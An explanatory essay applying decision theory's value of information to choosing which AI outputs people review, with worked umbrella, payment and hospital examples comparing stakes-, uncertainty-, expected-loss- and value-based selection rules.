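# Expected value of information as a rule for choosing which AI outputs people review

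## Why review must be selective, and what information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before making a choice than by choosing without it. The idea dates from the 1960s, when researchers in statistics and business used it to work out whether a sample or a forecast was worth its price. AI systems now produce more work than people can check, so someone has to decide which pieces to check. The value of information gives them a rule, which is to check a piece when the loss that checking would prevent, on average, exceeds the cost of checking.

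A company's AI agents might produce 300 pieces of work a day, made up of software changes, replies to customers and a few proposed payments. If four employees each spend five hours a day checking this work, and a careful check takes about fifteen minutes, they can check 80 pieces. The other 220 take effect without review.

An *output* is a piece of work that someone could check separately. A *review* is a person's examination of an output, and it can end in release, correction or withholding. The *default action* is what happens to an output if nobody reviews it, which here, as in most workplaces, is release. The *review budget* is the employees' twenty hours. An output's *review cost* is the time it takes to review, here a quarter of an hour, which can't be spent on another output. Its *error probability* (p) is the chance that it is wrong, estimated before anyone reviews it. Its *stakes*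 (L, for loss) are what the company loses if the output is wrong and goes out anyway. A chatty reply to a customer may have a high error probability and trivial stakes, and a large payment may have the reverse.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for answers from AI assistants. Reviewers work down a ranked list until the budget runs out, and every wrong answer below the cutoff remains visible to users. With a fixed budget, the ranking determines which errors reviewers can catch.

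### Review capacity in 2026

Work can quickly outgrow the number of people available to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company, who submitted 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before they take effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

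Even the 68% overstates human involvement. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment held steady at around half. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review." Human review is also thin beyond a single firm. Among 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% and visible human participation in about 16%. People may read code without leaving a trace, so the true share with human review is probably somewhat higher.

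He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality alongside the fall in reviews. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not receive unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after they took effect. These measures are coarse, as the researchers warn, and they miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes hard to maintain. Still, many of the lost reviews may have been worth less than the time they took. Whether having fewer reviews causes harm depends on which ones are lost.

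In other settings, the default is that nothing happens to an output until a person reviews it. Anthropic, the AI developer, used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source software projects for security flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's May update, lists 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Each output is a bug report, and the flaw stays unfixed if nobody reads the report. Of the assessed reports, 90.6% were valid, so the loss in this queue comes mostly from correct outputs that nobody acts on. Anthropic named the human capacity to triage, report and patch as the bottleneck, and some maintainers of the affected software asked the company to slow down. According to the security company VulnCheck,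 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project.

The most lopsided figures come from the monitoring of AI agents inside the companies that build them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) states, based on Anthropic's own reports, that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000 of the transcripts that already look suspicious. Ten times as many reviewers would raise that to one in 200. More staff would help a little, but at ratios like these, which transcripts people read matters far more than any plausible change in how many they read.

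### The price of a forecast

The theory behind such a choice predates AI systems of this kind by decades. In *Applied statistical decision theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) argued that a sample is worth buying only if it improves a later decision by more than the sample costs. According to the book's foreword, they wanted to let people apply the modern theory of utility and subjective probability to the economics of ordinary sampling problems, and they developed new analytic techniques to do so. Ronald Howard put the idea in a more general form in "Information Value Theory" (1966), using the example of a construction company deciding how much to pay to learn the lowest competing bid before submitting its own. He compared the profit the company could expect if a clairvoyant revealed that bid with the profit it could expect without help. The difference was the most that the information could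 be worth.

Information in this sense has value only through the choices it affects. If a person would do the same thing whatever the finding was, the finding is worth nothing to that decision, however surprising it is.

*The Value of Information in War* uses a standard example about whether to buy an umbrella. Someone in a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain, which will ruin the suit unless they have an umbrella. An umbrella costs $100 and will be of no use afterwards. There are two states of the world, rain and no rain, and two actions, buying an umbrella and going without. Going without has an expected loss of $50 (10% of $500), while buying costs $100 for certain. Without more information, the better choice is to go without.

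Now suppose the person can learn with certainty whether it will rain. They buy the umbrella only if it will, so their expected loss drops to 10% of $100, or $10. The $40 saving is the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI. The person should pay no more than $40 for any forecast, because no forecast is worth more than a perfect one.

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and a forecaster warns of rain on 80% of the rainy days and 10% of the dry ones. Rainy days with a warning then make up 8% of all days and dry days with a warning make up 9%, so the forecaster gives a warning on 17% of days.

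- After a warning, the chance of rain is 8 in 17, or about 47%. Going without would cost about $235 on average, so the person buys the umbrella.
- After no warning, the chance of rain is 2 in 83, or about 2.4%. Going without costs about $12 on average, so the person does that.

With this forecaster, the expected loss is 17% of $100 for umbrellas plus 2% of $500 for the rain that the forecaster misses, or $27 in total. That saves $23 on the original $50. This saving is the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI), a term that covers any imperfect information but is named for the statisticians' usual case, in which the information comes from a sample. If the forecaster charges $30, the person should decline, even though $30 is less than the EVPI. A price above the EVPI can be rejected without knowing how good the forecasts are, but accepting a lower price requires knowing that.

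A forecast can provide real information and still be worth nothing. Suppose a worse forecaster warns of rain on 30% of rainy days and 25% of dry ones. A warning then raises the chance of rain from 10% to about 12%, which makes the expected cost of going without an umbrella $59. That is still less than $100, so the person goes without whether or not a warning comes, and the forecast is worth zero. Even a perfect forecast would be worth zero if the umbrella cost $600, since nobody would pay that to save a $500 suit.

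### The general definition

Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, states the general case compactly. Write V(q) for the best expected result that a person can get by choosing well when their beliefs about the state of the world are q. They start with beliefs q₀. An experiment, which could be a forecast, a test or a review, produces one of several findings. Finding e has probability m(e) and moves the person's beliefs to q(e). Then

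value of information = Σ m(e) · V(q(e)) − V(q₀),

where the sum runs over all the possible findings. For the better umbrella forecaster, counting losses as negative results, this is −$27 − (−$50) = $23. If money has the same worth to a person however much they have, Ponssard notes, the quantity is also the highest price they should pay for the experiment. It never exceeds the EVPI and can fall far below it: in an example from Raiffa and Schlaifer that Ponssard reworks, the experiment is worth 25.25 and perfect information 70.

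For an ideal decision-maker, neither the EVPI nor the EVSI can be negative before costs, because after any finding the person can still take the action they would have taken without it. Choosing again can therefore only match or improve on that action in expectation. Mathematically, the expected result of each fixed action is a straight-line function of the beliefs, and V is the highest of these lines at every point, so V is convex. The possible later beliefs average out to q₀, and the average of a convex function over several points is never below its value at their average.

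That argument assumes an ideal decision-maker, who draws the right conclusion from each finding and ignores a finding that does not justify a change. A person who buys an umbrella at every warning from the worse forecaster spends $25.50 on umbrellas on average and still loses $35 to unpredicted rain. The total is $60.50, when ignoring the forecast would have cost $50. A reviewer who "corrects" sound work falls short of the ideal in much the same way, so a review can do harm even if the reviewer's time is not counted.

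The umbrella example also shows that uncertainty alone can't identify which outputs are most worth reviewing. With prices fixed, perfect information is worth $40 when the chance of rain is 10%, $80 when it is 20%, and $50 when it is 50%. Rain is most uncertain at 50%, but information is worth most at 20% because the two actions then cost the same on average. The chance at which this happens depends on how much each mistake costs.

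### Four rules for choosing outputs

Reviewing an output takes reviewer time and provides information about the output. The *value of review* is the expected gain from that information, before accounting for the reviewer's time. It depends on the probability of an error, the stakes, how often reviewers fix errors, and how often they damage correct work.

An organisation with a fixed review budget could rank its outputs in at least four ways. Under *stakes-only selection*, people review the outputs with the largest L. Under *uncertainty-only selection*, they review the outputs whose correctness is least certain. Under *expected-loss selection*, they review the outputs with the largest product p·L, ignoring whether a review would help. Under *value-based selection*, they review the outputs where review adds the most value for the time it takes.

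Value-based selection follows most directly from the theory, but it is also the hardest to apply. It requires a rough estimate of how bad each failure would be, which is all that ranking by stakes needs, plus an error probability for every output and an estimate of how effective reviewers actually are. A mistake in any of these can put the wrong output at the top of the list.

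## When a single output is worth reviewing

Suppose one of the company's AI agents has drafted a payment to a supplier. If the payment is wrong and goes out, the company loses $900, so L is 900. If the payment is correct and the company holds it back, the company loses $100 in late fees and goodwill. This $100 is the *withholding cost* (K), the loss from blocking a correct output or changing it for the worse. For now, assume reviewer time is free.

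Without a review, someone has to either release the payment or withhold it. If the payment is released, the company loses pL on average, since it loses L whenever the payment is wrong. If the payment is withheld, the company loses (1 − p)K on average. The better choice has the smaller average loss, min(pL, (1 − p)K).

### The value of a perfect review

A perfect reviewer always finds out whether the output is wrong. They release it if it is correct and fix or withhold it if it isn't, so neither loss occurs. The review saves everything the company would have lost by choosing blind:

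value of a perfect review = min(pL, (1 − p)K).

This is the EVPI for a choice between releasing and withholding. For the supplier payment it comes to:

| Error probability (p) | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if withheld | Better choice without review | Value of a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $9 | $99 | release | $9 |
| 0.05 | $45 | $95 | release | $45 |
| 0.10 | $90 | $90 | either | $90 |
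| 0.20 | $180 | $80 | withhold | $80 |
| 0.50 | $450 | $50 | withhold | $50 |
| 0.90 | $810 | $10 | withhold | $10 |

The value peaks where the two choices lose the same amount. Setting pL equal to (1 − p)K and solving for p gives

p = K/(K + L),

which here is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Below the peak, each extra percentage point of error probability adds $9 to the value of a review. Above it, each point takes $1 away.

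At p = 0.9 the payment is almost certainly wrong, yet a perfect review of it is worth only $10. The company should withhold it unread. All that a review could add is to rescue the one payment in ten that was correct after all, at $100 each. (If a reviewer could also turn a wrong output into a useful one, as often happens with software, the worth of the repaired version would come on top.)

The same formula applies to the umbrella example. L is $400, because a person caught in the rain without an umbrella loses a $500 suit but has saved $100. K is the $100 wasted on a dry day. The formula gives 100/500, or 20%, the same probability of rain at which a perfect forecast was worth most. L and K are always differences between the outcomes of the two choices in the same circumstances. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes how to convert gains into losses by subtracting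 each action's payoff from the best payoff available in the same state of the world. This gives the losses from the two mistakes and doesn't change the threshold between the two actions.

It can be right to withhold an output that is probably fine. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction even when it is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs it the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 purchase, L is $1,020 and K is $40, so refusal is better once the chance of fraud passes about 4%. For a $50 purchase, the threshold is about 23%. A phone call to the cardholder would be worth most when the chance of fraud is at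 these thresholds.

The same quantity appears in a model of why an AI system might accept human control. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot is unsure whether an action would be good for a person. It can act, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and wait for a decision. If the person always decides well, the robot's expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is the smaller of two expected losses: the harm it would do by taking a bad action and the benefit it would lose by forgoing a good one. If the action would cause a loss of L with probability p and a gain of K otherwise, the expected gain from waiting is min(pL, (1 − p)K). The researchers liken their theorem to the result that the value of information is never negative.

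### Two limiting cases

If the two mistakes are equally bad (L = K), the value of a perfect review is L times the smaller of p and 1 − p. This value is highest at p = 0.5, where the output's correctness is least certain. If L is also the same for every output, ranking outputs by this value gives the same order as ranking them by uncertainty alone.

In machine learning, the rule for that case is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for a program that sorts cases into categories. Every wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and declining to answer carries a fixed loss c, less than one half. The program should decline when the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, it should decline whenever the probability of "yes"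 is between 20% and 80%. Treating all mistakes as equally bad is a natural assumption when nothing is known about how people will use the answers, but a poor one for payments, where one of the two mistakes in the example costs nine times as much as the other.

In the other limiting case, nobody can withhold an output without reading it, perhaps because a customer is waiting for a reply or company policy forbids blocking work unread. The only alternative to review is then release, which has an expected loss of pL, so a perfect review is worth pL. Expected-loss selection ranks outputs by this value, which keeps rising with p. Whether people may block outputs unread therefore matters a great deal for the outputs most likely to be wrong. At p = 0.9, a review of the supplier payment would be worth $810, compared with $10 if people could block it unread.

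In Anthropic's search for security flaws, bug reports are withheld unless a person reviews them. A perfect review is therefore worth (1 − p)K, where p is the probability that the report is wrong and K is the loss from withholding a correct one. For a given K, the reports most worth reviewing are the ones most likely to be correct.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss errors and sometimes spoil good work. Let s be the *correction probability*, the chance that a review averts the loss when the output is wrong. Let f be the *false-correction rate*, the chance that a review blocks or spoils an output that was correct. Suppose that release is the default and that people act on what the reviewer decides. The company then loses p(1 − s)L on errors that slip past the reviewer and (1 − p)fK on correct outputs that the reviewer stops. Subtracting both from pL, the loss without a review,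 leaves

value of review = p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·K.

If p is 0.1 for the supplier payment and its reviewer has s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the first term is $54 and the second is $4.50. The review is therefore worth $49.50, a little over half the value of a perfect review.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same formula for medical tests, with illness in place of error and treatment in place of withholding; s is the test's sensitivity, and f is its false-positive rate. They trace the expression back to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to work out the average profit from tornado forecasts. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people take precautions by default. The equivalent case here is a payment that the company would withhold without a review. The reviewer then adds value by releasing correct outputs and does damage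 by letting wrong ones through, so the value of the review is (1 − p)(1 − f)K − p(1 − s)L. The two formulas give the same value at p = K/(K + L), where the value still peaks but is reduced to p(s − f)L.

With a fallible reviewer, either formula can turn negative. A manager who knows the reviewer's record should then ignore the finding, which makes the review worth zero. If a payment has p = 0.005, an objection from the reviewer raises the chance that it is wrong to about 6%, still below the 10% at which withholding becomes the better choice, so the manager should release it either way. If p = 0.5, a payment that the reviewer passes still has about a 30% chance of being wrong, so the manager should withhold it either way, although a perfect review would have been worth $50. Even if this reviewer's time were free, review would have value only when p is between about 0.9% and 21%.

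At p = 0.005, a manager who blocked every payment the reviewer objected to would lose a little over $2 per payment compared with not asking the reviewer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a result with the same structure for the reverse arrangement, in which an AI system advises a person. For a common class of loss functions, the benefit a person gets from information equals its value when used ideally, minus a penalty for misusing it. When the penalty exceeds that value, the person would be better off without the information.

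If a reviewer has the same accuracy, a, on correct and wrong outputs, then s = a and f = 1 − a. When L = K, the formula becomes L times (a − (1 − p)), so review helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI system. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves a version of this for any fixed set of cases and checks it by simulation. The paper's program predicts whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon on a given day, and it was right on about 93% of the days that it would have passed to an expert. Overall accuracy without review was 92.7%. Review by simulated experts who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%, and review by experts who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

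This break-even point is based on the number of mistakes, so it can mislead when some mistakes cost more than others. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would make more errors than an agent whose payments are correct 95% of the time. At L = 900 and K = 100, reviewing those payments would still save $31 each on average, because the reviewer's errors are mostly delays, which cost much less than the wrong payments the reviewer catches.

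A reviewer whose decisions don't depend on whether the output is wrong adds no value, however high the stakes. In that case s equals f, and review amounts to withholding some outputs at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about their robot, which never gains by waiting for a person who chooses at random. Their example of a bad reviewer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, and they say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

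### Adding the cost of the reviewer's time

A review is worth doing if its value exceeds c, the value of what the reviewer could otherwise do with the time. In general, c depends on how the reviewer divides time among many outputs, but for a single output it can be treated as fixed.

If the reviewer is perfect and the only alternative is release, an output is worth reviewing when pL > c, or p > c/L, where p is the probability of a fault, L is the loss that review would prevent, and c is the cost of review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this form and expresses the cost as a share of that loss. An answer with a 30% chance of a fault should go to a reviewer if review costs 20% of the loss, but not if it costs 40%.

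Where withholding unread is also possible, there is an upper limit as well as a lower one. Doctors have worked with such a pair of limits since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which Pauker and Kassirer derived a probability of disease below which a doctor should do nothing and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Testing pays only in between. For the supplier payment, the corresponding choices are to release it, review it, or withhold it unread. If a review costs $20, the middle range narrows considerably:

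| Reviewer | Review cost | Review pays when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $0 | 0% and 100% |
| Perfect | $20 | 2.2% and 80% |
| s = 0.6, f = 0.05 | $0 | 0.9% and 21% |
| s = 0.6, f = 0.05 | $20 | 4.6% and 16.5% |

If the fallible reviewer's time cost more than $49.50, the range would vanish, so the company should never ask them to review a payment of this kind.

Much recent work on AI systems leaves out withholding and treats the choice as release or review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, set out such a condition for software that reads figures off invoices and bank statements. Suppose a figure has probability q of being correct, so that q = 1 − p, and probability r of still being wrong after a review. Accepting it at once loses (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c and then loses rL. Review is the cheaper choice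 when c + rL < (1 − q)L, and dividing by L gives

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Review pays when the probability of error, p, exceeds r + c/L, where r is the probability of error after review, c is the cost of review, and L is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs $20 and leaves a 1% chance of error. If a mistake would cost $1,000, review pays when p is above 0.03. If a mistake would cost $100, p has to be above 0.21. If a mistake would cost $20, review never pays, even when the output is certain to be wrong, because the review costs as much as the mistake.

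Lonkar offers the condition as theory and has not tested it on real documents. One weakness is that it uses the same r whatever the chance of error beforehand. Reviewers who miss a fixed share of errors leave more behind when there were more to begin with. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and never spoils correct work, r is 0.4p, which is 1.2% when p is 3% but 20% when p is 50%. Replacing r with 0.4p turns the condition into 0.6pL > c, which is the earlier formula with f = 0. A company that measures r on its easy outputs and applies it to its hard ones will overestimate how much review reduces errors in the hard ones.

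*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) independently derives almost the same condition for a cheap AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior agent. At the end of the task, the cheap agent should hand over if its probability of being right is below the senior agent's reliability minus the ratio of the handover cost to the loss from an error. That reliability is 1 − r, so the condition matches Lonkar's. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, because handing over also saves the cost of the cheap agent's remaining steps. The same would apply when a person reviews an AI agent's plan before the agent has spent money carrying it out.

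### Why one confidence threshold does not suit every output

Reviewing every output below a single confidence level, say 90%, is simple, but it misses some worthwhile reviews and requires others that cost more than they save. Suppose a review costs $20 and leaves a 1% chance of error. An organisation using this rule would release a figure with stakes of $1,000 and an 8% chance of error, although a review would save $50 on average after its own cost. It would also review a figure with stakes of $100 and a 15% chance of error, spending $20 to save $14 on average.

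Outputs of the same kind can need different review thresholds. In their salmon study, Yu and colleagues assume that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. If a perfect expert is available, a prediction that the river is safe is worth reviewing once its chance of error passes 1%, while a prediction that the river is too warm is worth reviewing only above 33%. The thresholds differ only because the two errors have different costs.

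The researchers also varied the cost of a missed day. When a missed day cost 100 times as much as a review, their review policy cost 78% less than reviewing nothing. At ten times, it cost 19% less. At five times, it cost slightly more than reviewing nothing, 0.275 per day against 0.268. With exact probabilities, a policy that reviews only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review can't do worse on average than reviewing nothing, so the small loss probably came from errors in the probability estimates.

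An AI agent that decides when to ask a person also has a threshold for how likely it must be to be right before it acts alone, even if nobody chose that threshold. With a perfect reviewer, the right threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of an error, so it is 75% if an error costs four times as much as asking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) estimated the thresholds that eight language models applied when they had not been told the costs. Each model received decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction would be. Its threshold was the stated accuracy at which it asked a person half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%, which would be right if an error cost about twice as much as asking. For GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, it was 91%, which would be right if an error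 cost about 11 times as much. Two other models asked so readily that their estimated thresholds were above 100%.

None of these thresholds is wrong, since no costs were given, but a company that swaps one model for another may change its review policy without noticing. Stating the costs helped. When GPT-5-mini was told that an error cost four times as much as asking, and was given more room to reason, the share of its choices that matched the best policy rose from 65% to 87%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got almost every choice right after training on worked examples of the expected-cost calculation, even for a kind of decision not covered in training. Its score fell to about 84% when the researchers stopped telling it how accurate the prediction was, because it then made up a figure.

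### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes that losses are additive, meaning that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each output and that reviewing one output does not change the loss from another. Yu and colleagues rely on this assumption to prove that a limited number of reviews is best spent on the cases with the largest expected savings. It holds well for unrelated payments but less well for software, where two changes that are harmless alone can cause an outage together, so the stakes of releasing one depend on whether the other is released.

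It also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it regards a certain loss of $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equally bad. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, make the same assumption when they weigh the costs and benefits of health policies. The assumption is reasonable for losses that a company can absorb many times over. An average is a poor guide to a loss that could ruin the company, and some designs add a separate limit. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a check that lets AI agents act on stored information only if the expected loss is acceptable and the chance of a loss above a set size is below a cap. Lonkar similarly requires that error rates for critical items, such as amounts and account identifiers, stay below fixed limits before any document can skip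 review. A company can build some of this caution into L by counting very large losses as more than their dollar amount, though it then has to decide how much more.

The rule values one review of one output at a time. It leaves out what reviewers learn about other outputs, and it can undervalue a review whose finding matters only in combination with another. In an example of the second problem from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so each opinion alone could have no value. If their mistakes are independent, two flags together raise it to 83%. The same can happen with rare, serious errors in AI outputs, where one reviewer's objection might not be enough to stop a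 release but two would be. The second review need not add much work overall, since only the few outputs the first reviewer objects to need it.

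## Selection rules compared on the same six outputs

Suppose a hospital's AI tools have produced six outputs, and the staff have time to review two, at an hour each. Unreviewed outputs go out as they are, and reviewers never introduce errors into correct work, so the value of reviewing an output is p·s·L. The figures are illustrative and were chosen so that the highest stakes, the most likely errors and the most effective reviews fall on different outputs.

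| Output | Stakes (L) | Error probability (p) | Correction probability (s) | Expected loss (p·L) | Value of review (p·s·L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contract clause | $100,000 | 0.001 | 0.9 | $100 | $90 |
| B: open-ended forecast | $5,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $2,500 | $125 |
| C: invoice total | $4,000 | 0.10 | 0.95 | $400 | $380 |
| D: medication summary | $50,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 | $1,000 | $600 |
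| E: internal note | $50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | $22.50 | $20.25 |
| F: research synthesis | $20,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $4,000 | $400 |

The four rules choose four different pairs:

| Selection rule | Outputs reviewed | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-only | B and E | $145.25 |
| Expected-loss | F and B | $525 |
| Stakes-only | A and D | $690 |
| Value-based | D and F | $1,000 |

Value-based selection has to come first here because it ranks outputs by the quantity in the last column and the figures are exact. Two outputs picked at random would avert $538 on average, slightly more than expected-loss selection and nearly four times as much as uncertainty-only selection. A rule that uses true information about the outputs can therefore do worse than chance if it leaves out something that matters more.

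### Where the simpler rules go wrong

Uncertainty-only selection picks the internal note, which is wrong almost half the time. A wrong note costs only $50, so even a perfect review would save $22.50 on average. The forecast has higher stakes, but its reviewer corrects only one error in 20.

Stakes-only selection spends an hour on a contract clause that is correct 999 times in 1,000. It also selects the medication summary, the most valuable output to review, but if the queue held a second clause like A, both hours would go to contract clauses and nobody would review the medication summary.

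Expected-loss selection considers both stakes and error probability, but it still chooses the forecast over the medication summary. The forecast's expected loss is 2.5 times as large, but reviewers are 12 times as likely to correct an error in the summary, so reviewing the summary is worth 4.8 times as much. In general, a rule ranks two outputs in the wrong order when the factors it omits favor one output by a larger ratio than the factors it includes favor the other. Park and colleagues give this condition for a rule that ranks answers by error probability alone.

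Their benchmark contains an extreme case of the same failure. One ranking used the true answer key to identify the wrong answers and put the most severe errors first. With time to review 20% of the answers, this ranking left 97.7% of the wrong ones uncorrected, compared with 91.1% for random review. The size of the gap depends on the benchmark's scoring, which counts only errors that can be fixed mechanically from the source data and classes the most severe type as unfixable. A human reviewer could at least have withheld some of those answers.

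The forecast and the research synthesis both have low correction probabilities, but for different reasons. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the chance that a draft still contains an error after r hours of review as

p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the chance of an error before review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review can remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill at checking. For the forecast, p∞ is close to p₀. The information that would settle whether it is right doesn't exist yet, so a longer review would barely help. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe a similar limit on AI models: where the available information does not determine the answer, more training data will not make a model accurate.

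A reviewer can find the errors in the research synthesis, but checking the sources is slow. If p∞ is zero and the reviewer catches 10% of the remaining errors each hour, they would catch about 65% of the errors in ten hours. More reviewer time could therefore help with the synthesis, but not with the forecast.

### The case for stakes-only selection

The hospital can rank outputs by stakes before it knows how often its AI tools make mistakes. Lonkar proposes doing this for financial documents by sorting each type of information into one of five classes, from cosmetic to critical for safety, compliance or the law, before anyone tests the software. The class depends on how people will use the information, which they can judge without any statistics. A date might matter only moderately in a search index, for example, but belong in the top class when it determines a filing deadline.

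Error probabilities are hardest to estimate when errors are rare, as they often are in the outputs that matter most. Reviewing the contract clause would be worth more than reviewing the research synthesis if the clause's error probability were above 0.44% instead of 0.1%. By a standard formula that Lonkar gives, staff would have to check about 670 similar clauses and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true probability was below 0.44%. They would need to check more if many clauses came from the same template, because those would tend to be right or wrong together. A hospital that has checked only 50 clauses can't tell whether the contract clause belongs in the top two, and stakes-only selection protects the hospital if its estimate of the error probability is too low.

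The rule is also hard to dispute. If a bad contract clause gets through, the hospital would struggle to defend leaving it unread because a model estimated the risk at one in 1,000. The rule also ignores the AI tools' confidence, so a tool's overconfidence doesn't make its outputs less likely to be reviewed.

Stakes-only selection works best when stakes vary much more than the other factors. In the hospital's queue, stakes vary by a factor of 2,000, error probabilities by a factor of 500 and correction probabilities by a factor of 19. That helps explain why this rule does best of the three simpler ones, although different figures could easily change the order.

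### The case for uncertainty-only selection

Ranking by uncertainty comes from research on pattern recognition tasks, such as reading characters or sorting images. Chow's rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which also showed how the error rate falls as a program declines more cases.

For a yes-or-no question, the most uncertain answers are also the most likely to be wrong. If a program gives the likelier answer, its error probability rises steadily to a maximum of 50% as its estimate approaches 50%.

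Ranking by uncertainty and ranking by error probability can differ for outputs such as reports or software changes, which can easily be more likely wrong than right. An output with a 90% chance of error is as uncertain as one with a 10% chance, so uncertainty-only selection ranks them equally, even though the first has nine times the expected loss if the stakes are the same. The two rankings match for the hospital's outputs because none has an error probability above 50%.

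Later work calls the problem selective classification. A model answers some cases and declines the rest, and researchers measure the error rate among the cases it answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets a limit on that error rate and looks for the rule that lets the model answer the most cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem, which is to fix the share of cases the model answers and minimise the errors among them. This is close to the hospital's situation, where the staff can take on only two of the six outputs. (Both papers use "coverage" for the share of cases that the model answers by itself, whereas review coverage is the share that people review.)

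These methods usually treat all errors as equally serious. Hendrickx and colleagues note that researchers typically assume a constant penalty for declining a case, although it may vary in reality. When those assumptions hold, uncertainty-only selection has a practical advantage because it needs only the order of the outputs. A model that reports 99% confidence when it is right 80% of the time can still rank its outputs correctly, but multiplying its error probabilities by stakes requires those probabilities to be roughly right.

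The rule suits medical images because errors of the same kind do similar harm. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that detects a diabetic eye disease. If the algorithm puts the probability of disease at m, then m(1 − m) measures its uncertainty, which is highest at m = 0.5. This measure takes almost no computation, and using it to choose which images doctors should examine gave better results than leaving every image to the algorithm. Even with similar stakes, results improved further when the researchers trained separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors, and sent doctors the images where they were likely to do better than the algorithm.

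Uncertainty-only selection is also useful when review is meant to train a model. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) trained a program to recognise news stories on a given subject from their titles. Each of their ten subjects accounted for fewer than one title in 200, so a random sample would contain hardly any examples. They started with three examples, then repeatedly labelled the four titles whose estimated probability was nearest 50%, two above and two below, and retrained the program each time. After 249 rounds they had used 999 titles. Random selection needed up to 500 times as many labels to train an equally good program.

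Lewis and Gale compared this method with labelling the titles most likely to be on the subject. They considered the second method reasonable for finding the stories themselves but poor for improving the program. Similarly, staff who review outputs to catch errors should favour those that are probably wrong, but borderline outputs can be more useful for teaching a model. A label for the hospital's internal note might improve thousands of later notes, and the $20.25 in the table doesn't include that benefit.

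### The case for expected-loss selection

The hospital can use expected-loss selection without knowing how well its reviewers perform. This saves work, because measuring a correction probability requires finding the errors reviewers missed as well as those they caught.

A perfect review would save the entire expected loss, so on average no reviewer could save more than $100 on the contract clause or $22.50 on the internal note. Once the hospital knows that reviewing the medication summary is worth $600 and the research synthesis $400, it can drop the clause and the note (A and E) without knowing how good their reviewers are.

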